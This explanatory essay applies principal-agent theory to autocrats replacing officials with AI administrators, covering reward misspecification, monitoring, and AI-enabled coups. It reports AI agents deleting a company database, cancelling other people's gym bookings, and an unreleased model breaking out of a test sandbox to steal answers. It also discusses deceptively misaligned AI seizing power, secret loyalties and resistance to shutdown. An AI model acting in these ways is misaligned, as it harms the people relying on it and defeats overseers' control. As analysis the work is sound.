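# Whether an Autocrat's Principal-Agent Problem Reappears as an AI Alignment Problem

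## Delegation by rulers and the alignment of AI: the terms and the claim

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose aims or knowledge differ from the principal's. Economists developed the idea to study employers and employees, or shareholders and managers, and political scientists applied it to legislatures and bureaucracies. It applies at least as well to autocrats. A ruler who answers to no electorate still cannot collect taxes, guard a border or count a harvest alone, and the officials who do these things for him have their own careers, families and opinions.

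The alignment problem in AI research is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the standard case of misalignment, a badly defined objective, as what economists, lawyers and political scientists already call a principal-agent problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws the same parallel. An autocrat who replaces his officials with AI agents would face a principal-agent problem first with the officials and then, as an alignment problem, with the AI agents.

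### The governor and the grain quota

Suppose a ruler, the principal, has a governor, the agent, in a distant grain province. In a good year the province can spare 30,000 tonnes and still feed itself and sow the next crop. In a bad year it can spare 10,000. The ruler wants all the grain the province can spare, but only the governor knows whether the year is good or bad.

Hidden information is what the agent knows about himself or his task and the principal does not. A governor knows the size of the harvest, and he knows whether he himself is honest, competent and loyal to the ruler. If a good harvest yields 30,000 tonnes, a dishonest governor can report a bad year, ship 10,000 tonnes to the ruler and sell the rest.

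Hidden action is what the agent does that the principal cannot observe. Suppose the harvest depends partly on whether the governor has the canals dredged in winter, but the ruler sees only the grain that arrives in autumn. If little arrives, the ruler cannot tell whether the cause was drought or an idle governor. A ruler who punishes every shortfall will therefore punish some honest governors for the weather, but forgiving them all would let idle governors go unpunished.

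Agency loss is the gap between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent and what he actually gets. In the false report example above, a faithful governor would have sent 30,000 tonnes and the real one sent 10,000, so the loss is 20,000. Suppose the ruler sends inspectors, who cost him the equivalent of 3,000 tonnes and recover 12,000 of the stolen grain. He then has 10,000 + 12,000 − 3,000 = 19,000 tonnes, and the loss falls to 11,000. The inspectors' pay counts as part of the loss because a perfectly faithful governor would need no inspecting. *Governing AI Agents* notes that economists also count the cost of monitoring among "agency costs". The inspectors are agents too, and the governor may have bribed them.

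An overzealous official can harm a ruler as much as a thieving one. Suppose a governor who hopes for a post in the capital reports a good harvest in a bad year and ships 30,000 tonnes of grain, which is 20,000 more than the province can spare. He has met his quota in full, but by spring the villagers are eating their seed grain. The quota was a proxy for what the ruler wanted, which was a province that would keep feeding his cities and not revolt.

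Appointing an abler governor is risky, because an able man with grain, money and followers may become a rival. Political scientists call the resulting choice the loyalty-competence trade-off. Better surveillance doesn't remove the ruler's dependence on subordinates. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats who watch their populations with AI still rely on henchmen for coercion, and that these henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Even a ruler who knows that a governor is stealing still needs someone to arrest him.

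### Training an agent instead of appointing one

Now suppose the ruler replaces the governor with an AI administrator, meaning an AI agent that carries out administrative decisions with little or no human review of each one. The AI reads the village reports and the satellite images, sets each village's delivery, and orders the trucks and the dredging.

Older government software is a list of instructions in which a programmer has written a rule for each case, and an auditor can read those rules. To make today's AI models, developers run a very large network of adjustable numbers on great quantities of text, examples and practice tasks, while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the outputs score better on some measure. Nobody writes the rules of conduct that result, or can simply read them off the numbers. The ruler's engineers therefore have to specify his goal, which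 means stating it in a form that an agent can act on or that training can score. They also have to instil it, so that the trained system pursues that goal and not another that happened to score just as well. Finally, they have to check the result, both before and after deployment.

If the engineers in the grain province score the system on tonnes delivered, a tonne of seed grain counts for as much as a tonne of surplus, and the best-scoring policy empties the seed stores. The system then repeats the zealous governor's mistake. AI researchers call a measurable stand-in such as tonnes delivered a proxy. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who places the principal-agent problem between designers and their systems in the gap between the reward the designers specify and the objective they have in mind.

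Suppose the engineers notice this and score the system on deliveries over many simulated years, so that eating the seed grain no longer raises its score. Suppose also that the villages report their harvests more or less honestly in all those years. A system that tracks the real harvest and one that tracks the reported harvest will then earn the same score, so training will not favour the first. Both will also pass any tests drawn from those years. They will start to behave differently in the first autumn after the villagers learn to lie. *Governing AI Agents* says an incomplete goal is most likely to do damage in this kind of situation, a novel scenario that designers did not contemplate.

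Small versions of this problem have already been reported. "AIs as Modern Genies", by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), describes two AI agents that completed the tasks assigned to them. One hit a snag in a routine task at a company in April 2026 and ended up deleting the company's database and all the backups. The other got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

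Words such as "aim" and "loyalty", when applied to an AI system, need only describe the outcomes its behaviour reliably tends towards, so they do not imply that the gym-booking agent had ambitions. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to public administration in this way. AI systems lack intention, they write, yet their outputs can diverge from the principal's goals because of biased training data, errors in specification or poorly defined objectives. They call this divergence "technically induced rather than motivational". They also think AI worsens the problem of hidden information, since even technically trained administrators find it hard to audit how most such systems reach a decision.

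*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, which is somewhat reassuring for a ruler, although misalignment can still make them behave in undesirable ways. The paper expects this to change as agents come to act for many different people and organisations whose objectives are unknown to those who deal with the agents. Officials may have motives that present-day AI agents lack, but this difference may not matter much at first to a ruler who finds grain missing, because the loss is the same.

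### Whose goals

*Relative Principals* describes a model's objectives diverging from the true objectives for the system, "what we might colloquially call 'our values'". In an autocracy, it matters a good deal whose values these are. An AI system is ruler-aligned if it reliably tries to do what the ruler wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

Agency loss is a loss to the ruler, but some of it may save his subjects' lives. In a bad year, the ruler still orders 30,000 tonnes from the grain province because he means to sell the grain abroad and buy weapons. A ruler-aligned administrator ships it, and people starve. A human governor who hides 20,000 tonnes in village barns keeps the province alive, at an agency loss to the ruler of 20,000 tonnes.

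For this reason, successful alignment can itself be dangerous. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could replace even a coup's loyal supporters and leave the new rulers with an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". That outcome requires systems that serve the plotters well.

People also make the opposite mistake of taking harm to citizens as proof that an automated system has failed its principal. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, have collected cases in which governments delegated decisions to algorithms. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts, and a Royal Commission later found it "neither fair nor legal". In the Netherlands, a self-learning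 system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. These cases are strong evidence that such systems can hurt the public, but weaker evidence about what a ruler would suffer. The Dutch scandal did lead Mark Rutte's government to resign, but through pressure from a parliament and a press of the sort that autocrats usually try to weaken.

### Two governments' announcements

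In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, set a target of moving 50% of its government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that AI models could now work this way and that the government would use them "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He called AI the government's "executive partner" and said that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted it.

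Officials have since described the plan in softer terms. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of it, told a workshop of 600 employees that agentic AI "does not replace people" (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*), though the same workshop heard that his ministry and the Presidential Court were each aiming for 75%. When the project's strategic track opened in August, Huda Al Hashimi described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables" (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026).

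On 25 November 2026 the cabinet approved a full strategy. According to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, the target is now to move 50% of operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". The strategy also provides for training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time government operations take by at least half, and keeping at least 90% of the AI systems on secure government infrastructure. The cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries are to build and run their agents, and reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant the public can use from March 2027. Two days later the government named the first 17 companies and institutions to join FedAI, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. Nine technology firms, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and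 Amazon Web Services, are to help train the staff, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026).

"Supported by" is a weaker requirement than "autonomous". In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, judged the 50% target achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought that problems of trust, governance and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The November wording is closer to the AI-assisted version. Neither cabinet announcement gives a unit for counting operations, so the UAE could meet its target with very few AI administrators in the strict sense. The prime minister is trying to reduce his dependence on officials, but he depends on ministers to carry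 out the change. He will judge them partly by speed of adoption, which gives each of them a reason to count generously.

Russia has gone less far. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, told a Moscow forum in April 2025 that AI "can certainly replace half of public servants, possibly even more", with doctors and teachers among the exceptions, according to RT's *AI can replace half of Russia's civil servants*. His ministry's draft a few months later proposed only a voluntary experiment with routine paperwork and personnel work. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025), the draft kept AI away from state secrets and from socio-economic forecasting on the ground that no particular official could bear responsibility for its errors. In June 2026 Shadayev complained that only a very small share of officials used AI every day, according to Interfax's *Шадаев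 предложил добавить к обязательным требованиям для чиновников владение инструментами ИИ* (2026). By October the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, thought it quite possible to talk of a smaller public sector thanks to AI, but he conceded that adoption was slower than one would like, according to Life.ru's *ИИ уже работает в Минфине*.

No autocrat yet governs through AI administrators on any scale. However, two governments have proposed a figure of one half, and one of them has backed it with a deadline, a platform and a training budget.

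### The claim in four steps

The claim that an autocrat's old problem would come back as an alignment problem can be set out as an argument.

1. Rulers suffer agency loss because their agents' aims and knowledge differ from their own. The section on the case that AI agents would end the problem examines what officials cost a ruler, and the section on how autocracies test loyalty examines how well rulers can reduce that cost.
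2. The aims and knowledge of AI agents can also differ from the ruler's. The comparison of alignment with the management of officials tests this, and so do the two sections on stating goals and on deliberately vague orders.
3. The means of closing that gap are unreliable. This premise stands or falls with the sections on testing an AI system's loyalty, on loyal behaviour that fails in new situations, and on faults that many copies of one model share.
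4. So replacing officials with AI agents changes the form of the ruler's problem and does not end it. The section on whether AI administrators would serve a ruler worse than officials weighs this conclusion, and the one after it asks whether the problem restrains AI-run autocracy at all.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is easy to grant because it claims only that the aims *can* differ, though a ruler might reply that good engineers will keep the difference small. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the most likely to stop being true. If researchers find reliable ways to give a model a goal and verify that it has it, an autocrat can use them as well as anyone else, provided he has access to them.

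The conclusion is also limited to the kind of problem, not its size. If the governor and his inspectors leave the ruler 11,000 tonnes short each year and the AI administrator leaves him 500 short, the principal-agent problem remains, but the ruler is much better off. If the administrator instead runs well for nine years and in the tenth strips the seed grain from every province at once, the ruler may wish he had kept the governor and inspectors, and he might not be able to get them back. Wuttke and colleagues point out that once AI has replaced human expertise, a government finds it hard to take the delegated task back because the people who knew how to do it have gone.

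## The case that AI agents would end a ruler's agency problem

The case for AI administrators starts with how badly officials serve autocrats now. Some of the problem is theft and idleness, as with the grain governor, but rulers also choose incompetent officials deliberately. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that dictators pick "crackpots and fools" because mediocrity is the best guarantee of loyalty. If AI agents were both capable and safe, a ruler could have loyal administrators without accepting incompetence.

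### Why a ruler might prefer a mediocre minister

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained the choice in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off. A vizier, or chief minister, helps protect the ruler from plots, so plotters try to recruit him. If he joins a plot that fails, he will probably die. A mediocre minister can't tell a strong plot from a weak one, so joining is a bad gamble and he usually stays loyal. An able minister is good at assessing threats to the ruler, and the same judgement lets him see when he would gain from betrayal.

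Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. When a plot occurs, an able minister detects it 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%. The mediocre minister betrays the ruler in 5% of plots. Suppose the ruler survives a plot only if his minister detects it and stays loyal, and that the two chances are independent. With the mediocre minister he survives with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. With the able minister, whose betrayal rate is *b*, he survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − *b*). The able minister is the better choice only while

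0.9 × (1 − *b*) > 0.57, which means *b* < 1 − 0.57/0.9, or about 37%.

| Able minister's betrayal rate | Ruler survives a plot | Better appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | able |
| 20% | 72% | able |
| 37% | 57% | about equal |
| 50% | 45% | mediocre |

A betrayal rate of 37% is plausible if an able minister chooses which plots to join. Suppose he joins every plot that would succeed with his help and reports the others he detects. Then *b* is the share of plots strong enough to succeed with his help. If that share is one in five, the ruler survives with probability 0.72 and should appoint the able minister. If it is half, the probability drops to 0.45 and the ruler is safer with the mediocre one. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to give up competence.

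In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. This caveat applies even more to the numbers above.

Able officials also have better job prospects under another ruler. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a dictator who repeatedly chooses between a competent and an incompetent subordinate. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. An unemployed subordinate may find work again once the dictator has fallen. A good finance minister can expect the next ruler to want him too, so he has less reason to take risks for this one than a minister who got the job because he is the ruler's cousin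 and will probably lose it when the ruler falls. Soldiers can also expect the next government to need them, so they can bring a ruler down without a coup by staying in their barracks during an uprising.

In Zakharov's model, less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care more about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner, while those who care more about the future hire incompetent people more often. Long reigns therefore aren't associated with better economic performance, which Zakharov says is consistent with observation.

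The trade-off can also get worse over a reign. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a later theoretical paper, describes a cycle in which repression makes the dictator safer now but raises the stakes for him later, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, and makes worse decisions. The paper cites Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait as examples of the disasters that dictatorships produce. It argues that in such cases better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the leader's mistake.

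### Why a machine's betrayal rate might be near zero

The case for AI agents assumes that they combine high ability with *b* near zero. An AI administrator that detected 90% of plots and never betrayed the ruler would raise his chance of surviving each plot to 90%, from 57% with the mediocre minister. His chance of still being in power after five plots would be about 59%, compared with about 6% with the minister.

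The machine would not need to be very able or perfectly loyal to serve the ruler better than the mediocre minister. If it never betrayed him, it would need a detection rate only above 57%, slightly below the minister's own 60%. With a detection rate of 90%, it could betray the ruler in a third of plots and still leave him marginally better off than the minister would.

There are several reasons to expect a low *b*. Plotters can threaten a minister's children or promise his brother a province, but an AI system has no family, no career to advance and no use for personal wealth. Zakharov's outside option would not give it a reason to defect either. The next ruler might want to keep the same system running, but the system gains nothing from being kept, so a rival patron has nothing to offer it. Officials may also betray a ruler out of fear. A general who expects a purge may strike first, but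 a system that is indifferent to being shut down has no such reason, so the ruler could replace it without provoking a betrayal.

Rulers would also have to give up less to secure loyalty. The ruler in the grain province paid for inspectors, and most rulers also hand out land and contracts and forgive crimes to keep officials loyal. A ruler who had one able and loyal AI administrator could run a copy of it in every province, whereas a human official with the same qualities can govern only one.

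The most ambitious version of the argument is in the report on coups by Forethought, whose authors are Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all of them, including physical work through robots.
3. Such AI could be "singularly loyal" to one person or a small group, whereas a ruler has to earn human allegiance and keep earning it.
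4. A leader with such a workforce would therefore no longer need other people's cooperation, and would be free of whatever limits their refusal places on him.

The second premise concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration. In its April 2025 report, Forethought says that such AI is far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain.

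The third premise allows for AI systems that are not loyal to leaders by default. Forethought expects pressure for systems that follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions, especially in armies and governments, but worries that leaders will overcome it. In one of its scenarios, a popular president demands AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him continue. In another, a military crisis leads to the rushed deployment of robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first.

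Many autocrats have already weakened the courts and the press, so this part of the argument is probably stronger for them than for the democracies in these scenarios. But it mostly concerns what a leader could do without other people stopping them. Whether engineers could produce unwavering loyalty is a separate question, and Forethought thinks the danger of a coup exists whether or not anyone solves alignment.

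### Watching officials or replacing them

A ruler could address his agency problem by keeping his subordinates and using AI to help watch them, or by replacing them with AI. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier discuss both options in "The AI Autocrat", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. In an academic paper, Gunitsky calls them "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". He has also given a talk on the paper at Syracuse University, called "Autocratic Resilience in the Age of AI".

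Monitoring could loosen the trade-off between loyalty and competence even if it worked only half the time. The able minister betrays the ruler in 50% of plots. If surveillance exposes half of those betrayals in time, his effective betrayal rate falls to 25%, and the ruler's chance of survival rises from 45% to about 68% (0.9 × 0.75). The ruler can now risk appointing him.

An AI system can detect a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. It seems to have been so effective that the bureaucrats it monitored pressed local governments to roll it back, which they began doing in 2019. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats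 to use such surveillance to root out officials who work slowly on purpose, leak or refuse to cooperate. She considers these officials quiet guardians of democracy, but from a ruler's point of view their resistance is agency loss.

The simple model of monitoring counts missed plots but ignores false alarms. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 officials, ten of them disloyal, and his system flags 90% of the disloyal ones and 5% of the rest. It will flag nine traitors and about 50 loyal officials. If he purges everyone flagged, more than five in six of his victims will be innocent, and the remaining officials will know it. If he raises the bar for suspicion, he will miss more traitors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that every ruler who uses a predictive system faces this choice, and that the result is "threshold whiplash", in which regimes tighten control and then abruptly loosen it.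 Its main example is China. Better predictions would ease the trade-off, but when so few officials are disloyal, even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Monitoring also leaves the ruler dependent on the henchmen Lian describes. Substitution is meant to remove them, so the claim that AI will end the agency problem depends more on substitution than on monitoring.

Russian state television offers a small example. In March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign that read "Stop the war". Gunitsky and Schneier report that nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and a general climate of fear. AI presenters are another safeguard. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the RT network, said that a growing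 number of its presenters were not real people but had AI-generated faces and voices. She said they "don't need a salary or insurance" and that the police won't search their homes.

RT's generated presenters show that replacing people with machines can remove a particular opportunity for disobedience, since they will never wave a protest sign. But they are weak evidence about a machine that runs a province or decides which generals to trust. Reading a script aloud takes no judgement, and Egorov and Sonin's trade-off arises only where the ruler needs an agent's judgement.

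### Whether the problem vanishes, moves or comes back

If a ruler handed such work to AI administrators, his agency problem might practically disappear, but only if the systems were capable, they almost never betrayed him in the situations he actually faced, and nobody else could turn them against him. Some agency loss would remain because machines make mistakes, but it might be too small to matter.

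Gunitsky and Schneier think the problem might instead move to the engineers who build and run the systems. They call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned the empire. The ruler can't judge the engineers' technical work, and the engineers can decide which threats he hears about or delay an alert by a few hours. A country that rents its AI from abroad also depends on foreign companies and their governments.

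In the worked example, if the machine never betrays the ruler but its engineers do so in a fraction *e* of plots, he survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − *e*). This formula has the same form as the able minister's, so the same limit of about 37% applies. The ruler may still come out ahead, since he has far fewer people to watch and can afford to pay them very well. But he can't solve the problem by hiring mediocre engineers if he wants the machine to work. Outsiders might also take control of the machine. Forethought warns that a group with far stronger hacking abilities than everyone else could seize military AI systems. A secret loyalty built in during development could have the same effect.

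The remaining possibility is that the problem reappears inside the machine. The argument for a low *b* is that machines lack the motives that lead people to betray their rulers. That is enough only if nothing else can make a machine act against the ruler's wishes, and something else evidently can. In July 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated environment. The model had no family to protect and no rival had bribed it, but according to Raghavan and Schneier, it broke out onto the internet and into another company to steal the answers.

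OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally prevent hacking, and the model was pursuing its assigned task, so it acted more like the overzealous governor than the treacherous vizier. The episode shows that a system without greed or ambition can do serious things its controllers never wanted, but not that an AI administrator would join a plot.

Forethought also considers a worse case, in which the AI systems are deceptively misaligned: they appear loyal while pursuing other goals. A plotter might use them to seize power and hold it for a while before the systems took it for themselves. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model of human politics in which a dictator's right-hand man can similarly try to become the principal through a coup. Nobody has yet seen an AI system seize power from a government. Forethought thinks that leaders are less likely to rely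 on obviously misaligned systems, so the systems most likely to be given powerful positions are those that appear loyal, even if they aren't.

These possibilities can occur together. A ruler who begins to doubt his AI administrators will need someone to examine them, and the people best able to do it are the engineers he was already worried about.

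## How far alignment resembles the problem of managing officials

An AI administrator can lose a ruler's grain without wanting any for itself. To the ruler, the loss may look just like one caused by a bad governor, but the two can have different causes and need different remedies. Economists have a standard model of how a principal manages a human agent, and one test of the resemblance is how much of that model still applies when the agent is a machine.

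### Managing a governor whose preferences are fixed

In the standard model, the agent's preferences are fixed. The governor likes grain and dislikes winter work, and the ruler can't change that. He can only change the consequences of the governor's actions, through pay, monitoring and punishment, so that obedience is the governor's best choice.

Suppose the governor reports the harvest honestly but may or may not have the canals dredged. Dredging raises the chance of a good harvest of 30,000 tonnes from 40% to 80%, and a bad harvest still yields 10,000. The work costs the governor trouble that he values at 1,000 tonnes. The ruler sees only the harvest, so he offers a bonus *B* whenever it is good. The governor will dredge if

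0.8 × *B* − 1,000 ≥ 0.4 × *B*, which means *B* ≥ 2,500.

The ruler pays this bonus in four years out of five, so on average he spends 2,000 tonnes a year on work that costs the governor 1,000. The other 1,000 tonnes is an agency rent, which an agent earns on top of his costs because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The ruler should still pay the bonus, because dredging raises the average harvest from 18,000 tonnes to 26,000.

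Economists call the inequality above an incentive constraint. They add a participation constraint: the governor must prefer the post to his alternatives, or he will quit. An autocrat who can stop the governor from leaving can ignore the second constraint. He can drop the bonus and instead threaten that every bad harvest will bring a punishment the governor would give 2,500 tonnes to avoid. The governor then has the same reason to dredge, and the ruler keeps his 2,000 tonnes. But drought still ruins one harvest in five, so the ruler will regularly punish governors who did dredge.

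In the standard model, the agent picks the action *a* that maximises *U*(*a*, *w*), where *U* stands for his own preferences and *w* for the contract, and the principal chooses *w*. Engineers who train an AI administrator instead choose a training process, which produces *U*, at least as a rough description of how the finished system behaves. They want a *U* under which the best action is always the one the ruler would prefer. For example, a system that has learned to value clear canals will dredge them without a bonus. If training has gone wrong, however, the engineers may not know what the system has learned to value, so they can't design a contract around it either.

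### Rewards as contracts with gaps

A ruler could in theory control a governor with a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice nobody can write one for a province. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI designers fail for much the same reasons when they write a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. Neither drafters nor designers can think of every contingency, and trying is expensive. Contracts also omit things that no court could verify, such as whether the governor was patient with the village elders, while reward functions omit things that nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn.

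Parties to a contract may deliberately leave a matter open because they expect to know more later, and designers may likewise plan to revise a reward once they have seen the system work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine, predictable and largely unavoidable. They think designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

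They also see an apparent difference between human agents, who have preferences of their own, and an AI system, whose goal comes from its designer and so should in principle match the designer's. But the system gets the goal the designer stated, which may differ from the one the designer meant. If it is trained on the wrong goal, the system and the designer succeed by different measures, and one's success sometimes comes at the other's expense. On this view, a conflict of interest can arise even if the system starts with no interests of its own.

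A neat remedy for hidden action in economics is for the principal to sell the firm to the agent. In the grain province, the governor would pay the ruler a fixed 25,000 tonnes a year and keep the rest. Dredging would then add 8,000 tonnes to his own average income for effort he values at 1,000 tonnes, so he would do it without a bonus or an inspector. The arrangement requires a governor who doesn't mind risk and has large reserves, since in a bad year he would harvest 10,000 tonnes and owe 25,000.

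Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that, for an AI system, the equivalent of selling the firm is giving the machine the true human utility function. The governor needs only to own the grain, because he already wants it, whereas the machine would have to acquire everything the ruler cares about, including what he has never put into words. Applying this contractual solution to a machine would therefore require solving the whole alignment problem.

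Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, see a "deeper equivalence" between agency theory and alignment, although agency theory starts from an agent with goals of his own and alignment asks how to give an agent goals in the first place. A principal who offers incentives is working around parts of the agent that he can't rewrite, such as a dislike of hard work, just as programmers work around the limits of the software they build on. Principals also rewrite people to some extent. Parents try to instil goals in their children, commanders try to inspire their troops, and religion and morality do something similar for whole societies.

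Delegation can fail in the same ways whether the agent is a governor or a machine. The principal has to work out which goals would produce the outcomes he wants, convey those goals to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn them into the right actions. A ruler may believe he wants grain when he really wants quiet, well-fed cities. He may know this and still give an order that the agent takes as a demand for this year's grain. Or the agent may understand him but choose the wrong action, such as dredging the wrong canal.

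Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effect on others. This is close to being ruler-aligned. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and note that these could be different parties. For most autocrats they would be different, since a ruler is unlikely to train his own models.

The two problems are most alike in what the ruler is trying to achieve and less alike in how he can achieve it. Military academies shape officers, but this takes years, and even officers who absorb the lessons keep interests of their own, such as a pension. Engineers can shape far more of an AI system's conduct, which gives them more opportunities both to succeed and to make mistakes.

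### What a governor knows without being told

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room and finds a vase in her way. She walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will ignore the vase and may well knock it over.

A worker's contract has implied terms, such as not breaking her employer's vase. If she breaks it, her employer may charge her for it or dismiss her, other people may criticise her, and she may feel guilty. She learns these terms from courts, customs and her own conscience, which also give her reasons to respect them.

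Today's language models probably have much of the information, and most could explain why nobody wants a broken vase, but they may not act on it reliably. The AI agent that deleted a company's database in April 2026 almost certainly didn't need a contract clause to know that the company wanted to keep it. Guilt and the fear of dismissal help make people act on what they know, but a machine's tendency to do so has to come from training, as its knowledge does.

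Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need norms from outside the reward function. They consider writing one community's values into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends too much on the setting. If a robot is carrying medical equipment for injured people, breaking a vase hardly matters, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. A useful machine would have to work out which norms apply in each setting, as a human worker does.

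This remedy fits an autocracy less well. The worker and her employer can leave gaps in their contract because both expect a neutral process to fill them. A governor who disagrees with the ruler about an unwritten term can't expect a neutral judge, so he is more likely to guess what the ruler would want or to follow local custom, which may forbid taking seed grain from a hungry village. A ruler could lose 20,000 tonnes of grain that way in a bad year. The ruler would presumably prefer his AI administrator to fill the gaps with his own wishes, but people have written far less about his wishes than about vases, and some rulers keep their wishes vague on purpose.

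### Bonuses, inspectors and terror

The argument that alignment differs from managing officials is mostly about remedies. *Governing AI Agents* examines the three conventional remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) and finds that each is much less effective when the agent is a machine.

A bonus of 2,500 tonnes of grain gives no incentive to a system that has no use for it. Engineers could perhaps train the system to want resources of its own, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted in the article, points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. It would also give a rival patron something to offer, while the previous section's case for loyal machines assumed that he had nothing to offer them.

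The article adds that incentives often address the wrong fault. It argues that human agents do harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do harm through incompetence, when a task falls outside their training. Stronger incentives won't help an agent that is already trying and failing. But an autocrat's officials may be incompetent too, because the ruler may have picked them for their mediocrity. The contrast also doesn't cover the unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its test in July 2026, where the problem was, if anything, too much competence.

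An AI agent's decisions are hard to monitor because they are fast and numerous. Suppose an AI administrator sets deliveries for 10,000 villages a day and an inspector needs ten minutes to check each one. He can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take more than 200 inspectors, and the ruler would be starting to rebuild the bureaucracy he had replaced. He could check a sample or have other AI systems check the decisions, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that those systems can have the same faults. AI does make monitoring easier in one way, because the ruler can log every order it gives, which no governor ever allowed.

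For officials, enforcement means dismissal, legal penalties or disgrace. The equivalent of dismissal for an AI system is switching it off, which may be very disruptive once a government depends on it. Fines, prison and shame don't deter a system that doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. Training it to value its freedom could make matters worse, because it might then resist being switched off.

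Autocrats have often relied on terror for enforcement, which works only on an agent with something to fear. In the dredging example, a threat worth 2,500 tonnes to the governor replaced the bonus. The same threat has no effect on a machine, so the ruler loses the tool that satisfied the incentive constraint with the fewest resources.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that autocrats' biggest fear has always been a subordinate who becomes more powerful than they are and whom they can't control. He observes that generals, governors and relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while none fell to a democratic revolution. He thinks AI would be such a subordinate, and that it could easily learn to manipulate a paranoid ruler.

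A ruler's inability to terrorise machines matters less than it first seems to. Rulers terrorise officials because officials want things the ruler doesn't want them to have. Machines' lack of fear is already part of the case for loyal machines, since a rival can't frighten them either. The ruler would need terror only if a machine had some other reason to depart from his wishes. Harari's manipulative subordinate does have one, since it wouldn't manipulate the ruler unless it had learned to pursue something he didn't want. That reason would have to come from faulty training or somebody's design, and the ruler's inability to frighten the machine makes neither more likely.

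### Whether retraining deters or only corrects

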